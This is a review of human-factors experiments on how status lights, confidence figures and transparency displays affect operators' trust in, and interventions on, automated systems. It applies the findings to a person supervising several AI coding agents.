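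Having enough independent readings matters as much as how the display arranges them. A tank might have sensors for inflow, outflow and water level. If they show ten litres a minute flowing in and ten flowing out, but the level shows the tank losing two litres a minute, either the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong. The operator can't tell which, but she knows there is a problem. If the designer saves money by leaving out the outflow sensor and calculating outflow from the other two readings, the display shows ten litres in, twelve out and a falling level. These figures are consistent, so the operator can no longer see the problem. A display of an AI agent could mask a fault in the same way if it calculated "progress" from the agent's own count of completed steps.

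### Colours without a direction

A traffic light doesn't show the direction of change, and neither does a shape or a full set of current readings. An agent whose score has fallen to 0.6 gets the same colour as one whose score has climbed back to 0.6, though perhaps only the first needs help. A number or a dial has the same defect if the operator looks at it only occasionally. A graph over time shows the change, but she has to work out whether a rise is good (as with the share of passing tests) or bad (as with the error rate). A display could do this for her by marking every measurement that is moving away from normal, whatever its current value.

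Adding more colours to a status display may not help much. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task, which stood in for flying, while an alerting system helped them watch for conflicts with other aircraft. Three levels of alert showed no benefit over two. Amber may still be useful on some displays, but designers can't assume that an intermediate colour improves decisions.

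### Watching several machines at once

A person who supervises many machines has to decide which of them to look at. *Show Me What's Wrong*, a study from Aalborg University in Denmark by Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), builds on Olsen and Wood's fan-out model, which estimates how many robots one person can manage. The model depends on the neglect time, for which a robot can work unattended, and the interaction time, for which it then needs attention. In a simple form,

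number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If an agent can work alone for twenty minutes and then needs four minutes of help, the operator can help five others before returning to it, so she can manage six. But Cummings and colleagues pointed out that robots also wait for attention, for instance while the operator deals with another robot or regains her understanding of the situation. Including these delays cut the number of vehicles an operator could manage by 36% to 67%. If the operator needs six minutes to read an agent's trace before each four-minute intervention, she can manage only three agents (20/10 + 1). A status light can help her notice sooner that an agent needs help, but it does little to shorten the six minutes of reading, which separate measurements might reduce.

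In the Aalborg experiment, novices watched either three or six simulated robots follow planned routes on a map. Every five seconds, another robot strayed from its route and might stop unless it found its way back. In some conditions, a warning also appeared in a list of robots beside the map. Adding robots gave participants more places to look without increasing the total number of faults. The warnings only repeated information visible on the map, so the comparison isolates the value of directing attention. Bahodi and colleagues found that people were more likely to fixate on alerts when the interface showed them explicitly. Task difficulty also influenced how willing people were to let the robots act on their own.

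This supports one step in the case for summaries, that a light can direct a person's attention. But looking at alerts doesn't ensure good supervision. An operator who looks mainly where warnings appear will do well as long as every fault produces a warning, but may do worse than an operator without warnings when a fault doesn't produce one.

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, measured interventions directly. At Coventry University, 24 people supervised automated vehicles by video, in fleets of three, five, seven and nine, for fifteen minutes per fleet. They had to identify any vehicle that was stuck and assign it to another remote operator. Each video had a border that was green if the vehicle was moving, amber if it had stopped but probably only temporarily, and red if it might not be able to continue. A text message gave the reason for a stop, and a timer showed how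 long the vehicle had been stationary.

The amber alert normally came on after a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. Once in each session, the experimenters withheld it during a long stop. Participants then intervened more often, both in events designed to prompt an intervention and in events they were supposed to ignore, although the experimenters had expected them to overlook more vehicles that needed help. The alert seems to have made people less inclined to intervene in general, which reduced unnecessary interventions but also some that might have been needed. The result is not evidence that the alert helped people distinguish necessary interventions from unnecessary ones.

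Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel uneasy about an unresolved stop and prefer doing something to waiting, and that amber reassures them because the vehicle seems to be aware of its situation. Another possible explanation is that, without amber, participants may reasonably have suspected a malfunction. A vehicle that had just stopped kept its green border, which they had learned meant "not stopped," while the video and the timer showed that it had stopped. If so, the experiment shows what happens when people can check a wrong summary against more detailed information. A missing amber light might have had the opposite effect if the border had been all they could see.

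The text message mattered more than the border. Participants provided assistance 92% of the time when a vehicle requested it and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it didn't. The chance of an intervention was also strongly correlated with the length of the stop (r = 0.83). Stops to pick up or drop off passengers accounted for 54% of all unnecessary interventions. These stops averaged 45 seconds, longer than the other harmless stops, but participants also complained that they couldn't tell how the pick-up or drop-off was going, so either impatience or a lack of information could explain the correlation. Someone supervising a coding agent that has displayed "running tests" for twenty minutes is in much the same position, and a count of the tests completed so far might stop her from cancelling good work.

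### Faults every few minutes

Participants in these experiments had reason to expect frequent problems. The pilots had a failure on every approach, and a robot in Aalborg strayed every five seconds. In Coventry, each vehicle had an event designed to prompt an intervention about once every ten minutes, so a person watching nine vehicles would have met almost one a minute. An operator of AI agents may go for hours without seeing a serious fault. Gawron reports an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people detected a smaller share of automation failures when the automation was more reliable. Detection rates with the same displays would therefore probably be lower in ordinary work than in the simulators. The experiments also provide little evidence of how people would rely on a light that has been green for weeks.

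Which display is better might also depend on how rare faults are. Vreuls and colleagues argued that if equipment became as reliable as planned, crews might see the whole warning system at work only during training, so its meaning had to be obvious without much practice. One pilot told them that a malfunction late in the approach doesn't leave "enough time for ground school prior to runway contact." This reasoning favours a few unmistakable signs over a large panel, as long as they show crews what to do.

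Experience could have the opposite effect. Vreuls's pilots had flown for nearly 17,000 hours on average, but they learned the warning system in four practice approaches and used it for a single day. The Coventry participants played remote operators, and those in Aalborg were novices. After a year with the twelve agents, an operator may know that amber on agent seven nearly always means a slow server. She would then need the separate measurements less often, but she might also fail to open them when amber has a different cause.

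## Experiments on displays of an automated system's reliability or confidence

A screen can also show the operator how far to trust agent seven's work. It might show the agent's overall reliability, such as 75% of its past fixes being correct, which is the same figure for every fix. Or it might show the agent's confidence in the fix it has just proposed, such as 60%. Either figure could help her decide when to open a trace and when to leave the agent alone.

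### Confidence that changes from case to case

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated landing approaches in which they encountered icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, they did worse than the pilots without an aid, especially if they had the command display.

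McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing pilots an aid's changing confidence lets them tell when to ignore it, which they can't do if they know only that it is usually right. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that used a neural network to detect icing and help them respond. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a graph of its current confidence, which was high, variable or low.

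Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the truth. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response didn't work. The display therefore improved both calibration and intervention, a result few studies on this subject have found.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, note that the pilots with the graph were less likely to accept wrong advice, but that many reported a simple strategy of always rejecting low-confidence advice, some of which was correct.

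Reversing an agent's advice whenever its confidence is low can make an operator less accurate than accepting all of it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an agent recommends one of two fixes and is highly confident half the time. It is right in 90% of those cases and in 60% of the others, so an operator who accepts everything is right 75% of the time. If she picks the other fix whenever confidence is low, she is right in only 40% of the low-confidence cases and 65% of all cases. But if she examines the low-confidence cases herself and gets 80% of them right, she is right in 85% of all cases. Low confidence is a good reason to check the advice, but reversing it without checking helps only if low-confidence advice is wrong more than half the time.

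Tatasciore and her co-authors found that people mostly did not benefit from seeing an automated aid's confidence. In 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half of them also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This made no overall difference to how accurately they used the aid, how quickly they decided or how much they trusted it. When the aid was less confident, they were more sceptical of its advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected more wrong advice, but also more correct advice, and they took longer and reported a higher workload. Showing the aid's reasons did not change this pattern.

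The pilots may have done better partly because they could see how the aircraft responded and change course, while the students made only one choice per mission. The form of the confidence figure seems to matter less. Tatasciore and colleagues describe work by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots with help from an automated aid. The aid gave its certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used the aid.

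People can also follow a confidence figure closely and still make many mistakes. Spain and Bliss showed 41 students radar-like images for one second each, followed by an aid's confidence that the image contained a target. With clear images, the students reported a target in about 77% of trials when the aid showed 75%, in 52% when it showed 50% and in 34% when it showed 25%. These rates roughly matched the aid's confidence, but at 75% the students also reported a target in 63% of the images that had none, compared with 36% when they had no aid.

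Some of those false alarms could have come from sensible use of the aid rather than blind obedience. The displayed figures were accurate, so three-quarters of the images marked 75% did contain a target, and someone who has barely seen an image should say "target" more often when targets are common. A second result is harder to justify, because students given the same figure responded differently depending on how the aid was named and described. Half had a "SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR", described as highly advanced, and the others had a "CONTRAST DETECTOR", described as obsolete. With poor images and a displayed confidence of 75%, students with the "super" version reported a target in about 20 of 24 trials and the others in about 18.

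### Showing drivers how close the automation is to its limits

Such displays have a different use in cars, where automation may work well until the road or the weather exceeds what it can handle. A warning light with one threshold comes on only when that limit is reached. In *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, Seppelt (2009) developed a display for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The display used visual and auditory signals to show drivers continuously how the current situation affected what the cruise control could do. It was meant to help them notice the system nearing its limit while they still had time to act. Seppelt made the fairly modest claim that such feedback was a "viable means" to promote calibrated trust and reliance.

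Simulator studies support showing people when an automated system is uncertain. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, all participants did other tasks as the car drove, but only some saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, those with the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also had better situation awareness and knew more about the automation's fallibility, yet they rated their trust in it higher.

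Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a finer confidence display, with seven bars on the instrument panel. Drivers who had it took over faster when they needed to and could also spend longer on other activities. These are the hoped-for effects of a good confidence display, which should let operators attend to other things when all is well and alert them when something is wrong.

But a display on the instrument panel takes up some of the attention it is meant to save. Kunze (2017) pointed out in *Enhancing driving safety and user experience* that drivers have to glance at the panel regularly to see changes in uncertainty, and may miss some. Later simulator work with eye tracking found that drivers could adjust where they looked to the level of uncertainty and took over more safely, but that the visual display also significantly raised their workload and interfered with their other tasks. The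 evidence therefore conflicts on whether drivers can do more of another task while such a display is on. The added workload would probably be greater for an operator watching twelve confidence figures than for a driver watching one.

Even a large change in a display can fail to change behaviour. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants could let a drone inspect for potholes automatically or do the inspection manually. Bad weather then made the automatic inspection less reliable than the participants. Visual and sound effects made the weather obvious, and a reliability indicator dropped sharply. Participants who had only these signs kept relying on the automatic inspection about as much as before. Other groups also received an explicit cue when they seemed to be trusting it too much. In the bad weather, these groups were better at distinguishing road with potholes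 from road without them, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

People had the information and carried on anyway, which casts doubt on the idea that operators only need the right number on the screen. Replacing a green light with a percentage may therefore leave the operator of the twelve agents just as passive when the percentage falls, unless the fall triggers an alert. But such alerts bring back the false alarms that a percentage might have avoided.

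### One success rate for two kinds of answer

Designers also have to decide which reliability figure to show. A detector that looks for threats gives two kinds of answer, an alarm or silence, and these can differ greatly in how often they are right. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three ways of describing the same detector:

- Its overall success rate, the share of all its answers that are correct.
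- Its predictive values, the share of alarms that are correct and the share of silences that are correct.
- Its hit and correct-rejection rates, the share of threats that set off an alarm and the share of safe scenes that do not.

Sixty students used a joystick to steady a drifting circle while a detector searched drone photographs for a person. In each ten-second trial, they could switch screens to check the four photographs themselves, but they couldn't see the circle while they did. Compliance meant reporting a threat without checking when the detector gave an alarm, and reliance meant doing nothing, also without checking, when it gave none. Each student completed 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one.

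| | Overall success rate | Predictive values | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown, less reliable detector | 74% | 54% of alarms, 92% of silences | 87% and 69% |
| Reliance | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Compliance | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Total score, out of 15 | 10.58 | 10.97 | 9.93 |
| Figures shown, more reliable detector | 90% | 78% of alarms, 97% of silences | 93% and 89% |
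| Reliance | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Compliance | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Total score, out of 15 | 12.15 | 12.22 | 11.38 |

The overall success rate is an aggregated display. The less reliable detector gave 24 alarms, of which 13 were right, and 26 silences, of which 24 were right. Overall, it was right 37 times out of 50, or 74%. A student who saw only this figure had reason to expect about a quarter of silences to be wrong, but only 8% were. She would check far too many silences, and students shown the overall rate did check more of them than students shown predictive values.

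The same student would also expect alarms to be more accurate than they were. Compliance was indeed higher with the overall rate than with predictive values, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the more reliable detector, the overall rate (90%) was closer to the accuracy of a silence (97%), and the gap in reliance was smaller.

The students relied on the automated system least when they were shown its hit and correct-rejection rates. To turn these rates into predictive values, they had to estimate how common threats were and then do a calculation that people find hard.

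Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so if 92% of silences are correct, someone should leave 92% of them unchecked. This is doubtful, because nobody knows in advance which silences are wrong. Checking a silence could add at most 0.4 points to the detection score on average, and switching to the other screen and back took one second out of ten. A student who wanted the most points should probably have left every silence unchecked, and the students given predictive values still came closest to doing so.

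For the less reliable detector, reliance differed by 37 percentage points between the group shown the overall rate and the group shown predictive values. Average trust was 53 out of 100 in both groups, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed this difference. Both groups had significantly higher total scores than the group shown hit rates, mainly because they tracked the circle better, but their scores did not differ significantly from each other. Some students also said they checked the photographs because steadying the circle was boring, which would have lowered reliance and compliance in every group.

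### Telling people how far to believe an alarm

Du and colleagues gave every group some reliability information, so their experiment can't show that predictive values are better than no information. A study they describe, by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), suggests that they can be. Participants used a device to tell friendly soldiers from others. Its "friendly" label was always right, but a soldier labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Telling participants how often "unknown" meant a real target improved their trust and reliance. A single success rate for the device would have combined the perfectly reliable label with the doubtful one.

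Graded alarms convey the same information in the alarm itself, for instance by using "caution" for a possible threat and "warning" for a likely one. People generally trust and follow alerts more when they signal a likelier threat. In a sonar task by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), rings showed how likely each echo was to be a target but did not seem to make people better at distinguishing targets from noise. As with the extra alert level for student pilots, a more detailed display did not necessarily lead to better decisions.

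People also learn from experience how far to believe an alarm. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people more often obeyed alarms without checking when more of the alarms were true, and more often accepted silences when more of the silences were correct. They checked the automation's answers more when it was less accurate. In Schuler's own experiments, participants with likelihood information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those without it.

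Schuler's participants received feedback after each trial, so they could work out the detector's accuracy. An operator of coding agents gets much less feedback. If she leaves an agent alone because its status is green, and it has introduced a subtle bug, she may not find out for weeks. A displayed predictive value could therefore be more useful to her than to them, but someone would first have to find out how often the green status was wrong.

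Knowing how often alarms are true matters less to an operator who can easily check the current one. Schuler considers access to data for checking an alarm when working out the best response to it.

### When one bad aid lowers trust in good ones

People may not adjust their trust in each component separately, even when a display gives a separate figure for each one. Researchers call trust system-wide when a failure in one component lowers trust in all of them, and component-specific when it lowers trust only in the component that failed.

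*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes early experiments by Lee and Moray in the 1990s. Participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could run by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem sometimes failed while the other two worked perfectly. Trust was component-specific, in that participants' trust in the faulty subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others.

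Keller and Rice found the opposite in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Participants used two aids side by side, one perfectly reliable and one not, and tended to treat them as a single unit. Two aids might be too few to generalize from, so in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2011), Geels, Rice and colleagues had participants monitor four gauges with aids that recommended when to diagnose a failure. The aids were either 70% or 100% reliable. Participants did better overall when they received information and feedback about the aids, but they still followed a largely system-wide strategy, judging by how often they agreed with each aid.

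Because the measure was agreement with an aid, the bad aid affected operators' behaviour and not just their opinions. Operators should always agree with an aid that is always right, so any disagreement with it is their error. Lopez and colleagues report that the effect is usually smaller for the good aids than for the bad one, so people distinguish between them to some extent. They also cite an experiment by Bean, Rice and Keller in which system-wide trust worsened performance with all the subsystems, whatever their reliability.

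The pattern has since appeared in tasks with drones and transport automation. In the most recent example, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), people monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. They trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other drone had low reliability.

Inexperience may explain system-wide trust better than workload does. Lee and Moray's participants worked with the plant over several days, whereas most later studies gave students less than an hour. An operator who has spent a year with the same twelve agents may well know which ones to doubt. Workload is another possible explanation, because busy people may not have time to track each aid separately. Lopez and her co-authors note that the studies that found system-wide trust often used time limits, difficult tasks or a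 second task. But system-wide trust persisted when Rice and Geels removed the second task in one experiment.

### Attempts to keep trust separate

Giving people figures for each component helps only partly. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had participants supervise four drones that identified targets as friendly or hostile. Du and colleagues summarize the study as finding that participants who knew the rate of correct identifications used better strategies and performed better. Lopez and colleagues add that feedback on every drone stopped participants from trusting all four equally, but one unreliable drone still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

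Making the components look different was less successful. Kluck and colleagues (2018) gave some participants four similar drones and others four that differed in colour, size and wing shape, but both groups showed system-wide trust. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people noticed the differences but still thought of each as just another drone.

In one experiment, 82 students used a simulated smart-home app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. All the lights worked for the first 12 trials. In the remaining 48, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time, while the lights in the other rooms always worked.

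Trust in the living room fell in both conditions, from 45 to 24 out of 100 with four voices and from 47 to 21 with one. Trust in the other rooms stayed in the low to mid forties with four voices but rose from about 46 to between 63 and 68 with one. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as people trusting the system as a whole when it had one voice and trusting each component separately when it had four.

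That interpretation stretches the term. With one voice, distrust did not spread to the good rooms, so four voices had no contagion to prevent. The good rooms instead looked better, perhaps by comparison with the living room. The single-voice group ended up better calibrated, since the other rooms never failed and deserved more than 42 out of 100. Lopez and colleagues consider this possibility but think it less likely, because the other rooms' reliability had not changed. The number of voices had no significant effect on how often people used the automation, and both groups used the living-room assistant less than the others. Giving each agent a name and a personality is not yet proven to help an operator who is slow to distinguish between her agents.

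### One figure for several parts

Together, these experiments suggest that a confidence display can improve reliance when it gives people information about the specific decision they are making. A single figure for several components may make reliance worse. If three of an agent's four tools never fail and the fourth fails 30% of the time, their average reliability is 92.5%. An operator who applies that figure to each tool will needlessly doubt the three reliable ones and expect the fourth to fail only 7.5% of the time.

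Four separate figures would correct the arithmetic, but the gauge experiments suggest that some distrust would spread anyway. This is sometimes justified. The experimenters set each aid's reliability independently, whereas twelve coding agents may all run on the same language model. If one misreads a certain kind of instruction, the others may too, and the operator would be right to check them. Lopez and colleagues similarly suggest that when a plant is safe only if every subsystem works, an operator should stop using all the subsystems as soon as one becomes unreliable.

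There does not seem to be a published experiment that directly tests the effect of combining several components' confidence figures into one. Such an experiment would show some people a combined figure and others a figure for each component, make one component unreliable, and count how often people check or override each one. Du and colleagues compared a combined figure with separate ones, but for the two answers of a single detector. Walliser's drone experiment shows the effect feedback on each component can have, but not how it compares with one figure for all four.

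Research on cars has used the displays closest to those this report considers. In *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues studied the effect of showing uncertainty separately for different driving functions. In a simulator, the effect on takeovers depended on experience, and less experienced drivers benefited most. Interviews suggested that extra workload was a major obstacle to those benefits. These results concern how well drivers took over and don't show whether doubt about one function spread to the others.

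Jansen, Colley and colleagues also displayed uncertainty separately for pedestrian detection, vehicle recognition and the prediction of what pedestrians would do. Fifty people watched driving videos with these displays twice a day for three days, a longer exposure than in most of the trust experiments. However, the measures were ratings such as trust, perceived safety and workload, which can't show whether viewers would have taken over the driving.

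## Experiments on showing operators what automation is doing and why

If an agent reports 60% confidence in a fix, the operator has a reason to check it but doesn't know what to look for. A display can also show what the agent is trying to do, why it chose the fix and what it expects to happen next. Most experiments on such displays come from military research, in which software steers robots, plans routes or recommends which vehicles to use. Many of these experiments follow the same model of what operators need to see.

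### Three levels of information

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out that model at the US Army Research Laboratory. By "agent" they meant software or a robot that acts with some independence, with or without a language model. They took the three parts of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) from a theory by Endsley (1995), and for each part they listed matching information about the agent. If agent seven's payment tests keep failing, the three levels might look like this:

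| Level | What the operator sees | Agent seven's display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Goal: get the payment tests to pass. Now: tests failing. Next: rewrite the currency converter. |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints on it | The tests time out, so the converter is probably too slow. No permission to change the test server. |
| 3 | Expected outcome, chance of success, uncertainty | Rewrite takes 40 minutes, 70% chance of passing. Unknown: whether the server itself is slow. |

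An amber light gives the operator less information than level 1. At level 1, rewriting the converter looks sensible. At level 2, an operator who knows that the test server has been slow all afternoon can see that the agent has probably misread the time-outs and can stop it before it rewrites working code. At level 3, she also knows roughly what would be lost if the agent carried on.

Experimenters usually add each level to the ones before it, but Chen and colleagues didn't think operators always need all three. Someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Chen and colleagues also didn't expect transparency to increase trust, since trust ought to fall if a display reveals that an agent is unreliable. They expected workload to rise because there is more to read, unless the display saves the operator work, for instance by calculating the chance of success.

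Chen and colleagues also listed the ways an operator can respond. When the agent is right, she can accept its decision or wrongly override it. When the agent is wrong, she can accept its decision, override it and correct the mistake, or override it and make a different mistake. An operator who stops agent seven's rewrite and then tells the agent to delete the slow tests makes the last kind of error. Many experiments offer people only two options, so they can't detect this kind of error.

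### Status alone, or status with reasons

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students watched a display of a simulated ground robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the robot's current status. A second group also saw its reasoning, shown as regions of the map that would help or hinder it. A third group saw all of this plus the robot's projected status and the uncertainty of that projection.

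Boyce and colleagues expected each addition to improve situation awareness, raise trust and increase workload. The three groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how well they answered questions about what the robot was doing. On one of the trust questionnaires, trust rose during the experiment only in the second group. The report's abstract nevertheless concludes that such displays have the potential to improve soldiers' trust and situation awareness, which is a stronger conclusion than the results support. The students watched and answered questions but made no decisions, so the experiment can't show whether showing reasons leads to better interventions.

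In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether seeing an agent's reasoning would make people less complacent, that is, less likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while searching for targets. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of which were wrong.

In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative, and access to the agent's reasoning reduced complacency. But when the display included one more piece of information that made the situation more ambiguous, complacency returned, performance fell, and trust matched the agent's reliability less well. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency. Individual differences,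 measured with tests of abilities such as spatial orientation and working memory, seemed to matter more.

The agent's reasons may have added less in the second experiment because participants could compare the routes for themselves. In the first, the reasons were most of the evidence participants had about a route they could not otherwise assess. This explanation fits the calculation for agent seven's amber light, where information had value only if it could change the operator's decision. It is still a guess, because different people took part in the two experiments, which makes a comparison between them weaker than one within either experiment.

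The return of complacency is the more worrying result for designers who like to add details. Suppose agent seven's display gave the agent's reason for the rewrite and added "server status last checked 50 minutes ago." With this extra information, the operator might doubt the reason without being able to resolve the doubt, and so use less of what is on the display and leave the decision to the agent.

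### Judging an aid's recommendations

Experiments at the University of Western Australia have produced the most consistent evidence in favour of transparency. Participants usually choose between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from an automated aid, the same task Tatasciore and colleagues used to test confidence information. They compare how long each vehicle would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others would discover it. The three criteria have different weights, and rain or other conditions en route can change a vehicle's figures.

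Tatasciore and colleagues varied transparency in the same experiment. Each student did 100 missions with a basic display, which showed how the aid assessed the importance of each criterion. In another 100 missions, they also saw how it made its calculations, which conditions it took into account and how it predicted these would affect both plans. With the fuller display, the students used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported lower workload. They also rated the aid as more trustworthy and easier to use.

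The lower workload goes against what Chen and colleagues expected, but the task may explain it. To check the advice with the basic display, students had to work out the effects of the conditions themselves, whereas the fuller display already showed many of those effects. Extra information may therefore reduce workload when it saves operators from working something out in their heads. The experiment can't show which part of the display helped, because the reasons and the projected outcomes appeared together.

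A similar experiment, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), again found that transparency improved accuracy, decision time and workload. It also tested a warning to take more time and check the display carefully, given to people whose trust seemed too high or too low. The warning didn't make them more accurate. The evidence on such warnings conflicts, since explicit cues about excessive trust helped somewhat in the pothole experiment with the drone, although a reliability indicator didn't.

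### Agreeing more often with good advice

Tatasciore and colleagues report that in earlier experiments by the Western Australian researchers, transparency helped people tell good advice from bad but also made them more inclined to agree, a drawback that an improvement in accuracy can hide. Accuracy improved mostly because people accepted more correct advice, and less because they rejected more wrong advice. In an experiment by Bhaskara and co-workers (2021), people with a more transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling it from correct advice.

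A made-up example shows why the distinction matters. An aid gives 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right.

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 75 | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong advice rejected, of 25 | 15 | 14 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 75 | 84 |

The fuller display raises accuracy by nine percentage points, even though the operator accepts one more piece of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the two displays are equally good. With the basic display, rejecting right advice does 15 units of harm and accepting wrong advice does 100. With the fuller display, the figures are 5 and 110. If the ratio is higher than ten, as it may well be for an agent that can delete a company's database, the operator is better off with less transparency.

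*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) raises the same worry. Transparency did not make decisions more accurate or change workload, but people checked the automation less and no longer took extra time over missions with a high decision risk. The paper counts both changes as benefits, which is fair if the checking was redundant. But an operator who has read a plausible reason may also check less because she feels that she has already checked. In that case, checking less stops being a benefit when the agent gives a plausible reason for a bad decision.

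*The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that transparency improved the accuracy of participants with better attention control, but not of those with worse attention control. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide about each mission. Transparency improved accuracy overall, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. An operator watching twelve agents may be under similar time pressure to the people who had 12 seconds.

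Operators might then prefer to choose how much they see. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting people choose the level of transparency made them no more accurate than a fixed level did. People who could hide detail also did no worse, so the result doesn't count against offering detail on demand. It does suggest that operators don't reliably know when they need the detail.

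Operators can be given some of the explanation before the work starts. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports an experiment on avoiding collisions at sea in which the instructions described which attributes of the situation an imperfect aid used for its recommendations. People followed the aid more and performed better. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation had no benefit. Telling operators once what an agent considers takes none of their attention later, but it can't alert them to a particular mistake by the agent.

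### Why the reviews disagree

Reviewers have reached different conclusions from this literature. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early studies based on levels of transparency. Operators generally performed better when they could see the agent's reasoning, but in some studies they performed worse when given further information. Transparency did not seem to affect response time or workload.

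Bhaskara found that studies directly contradicted each other on trust. In a study by Mercado and colleagues, trust rose only when the display also included uncertainty. In one by Selkowitz and colleagues, trust rose when the display included the agent's reasoning, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Findings on usability also conflicted. Participants in Mercado's study rated the system as more usable when they saw reasoning and uncertainty, but adding uncertainty lowered usability ratings in a study by Stowers and colleagues.

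Later reviews had a broader scope. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) compared two of them, one by van de Merwe and colleagues and the other by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, with her own statistical analysis.

| Review | Studies | How it compares them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara (2017) | 5 | Levels of transparency | Reasoning usually helps performance; the fullest display is not always best |
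| van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) | 17 | Type of task | An overall trend towards a benefit, which varies with the task |
| Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) | 81 | Not specified | More accurate use of automation |
| Rajabiyazdi (2023) | 46 eligible, 10 in one analysis of performance | Kinds of information added | No reliable average gain in performance |

Tatasciore and colleagues read the 2022 and 2023 reviews as evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without requiring more time or effort. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi concluded that one cannot say transparency improves performance on average, at least in studies comparable to the ten she analyzed. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a display can help in many experiments and still have no dependable average effect if it worsens performance in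 others.

The choice of studies explains part of the difference. Bhaskara's five studies came from one line of research, with similar tasks and a shared model. Rajabiyazdi searched much more widely and accepted any randomised experiment that disclosed information about automation and met her other criteria, whether or not its displays followed the Army model. She then separated experiments that added one kind of information from those that added two or more. The Western Australian display adds calculations, conditions and projected effects together, so it belongs with the second group. If several items help only in combination, an analysis of single additions will not show the benefit.

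Outcome measures also differ. Of the 46 experiments, 38 measured trust, but only 30 measured task performance and 12 situation awareness. Rajabiyazdi cites a study by Adhikari and colleagues (2019) in which people given more information performed worse but said they understood the system better. That study would count as a success in a review of self-rated understanding. "Performance" also covers different things, since higher accuracy can come from accepting good advice or from rejecting bad advice.

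The statistical method also sets a harder test than a count of favourable studies. Rajabiyazdi expressed each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two conditions in units of the standard deviation, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. She then used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study, with a mean μ and a spread τ. If SE is the uncertainty of the estimated mean, then approximately

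confidence interval for the mean = μ ± 2 SE,

prediction interval for a new system = μ ± *t* √(τ² + SE²),

where *t* is about 2.3 with ten studies. Suppose, to take invented figures, that μ is 0.3, τ is 0.3 and SE is 0.12. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.54, so transparency would help on average. But the prediction interval runs from about −0.45 to 1.05. A designer who added transparency to a new system could still make its operators noticeably worse. With Rajabiyazdi's ten studies, even the average gain was uncertain.

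She acknowledges gaps in her analysis. Many experiments reported their data incompletely or in a form she could not use, and she had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or looked for publication bias. If journals are more likely to publish studies of successful displays, the true average is probably lower than the published one. Only one of the ten studies tested highly skilled people. Her failure to find a reliable average in ten mixed experiments also doesn't show that none exists.

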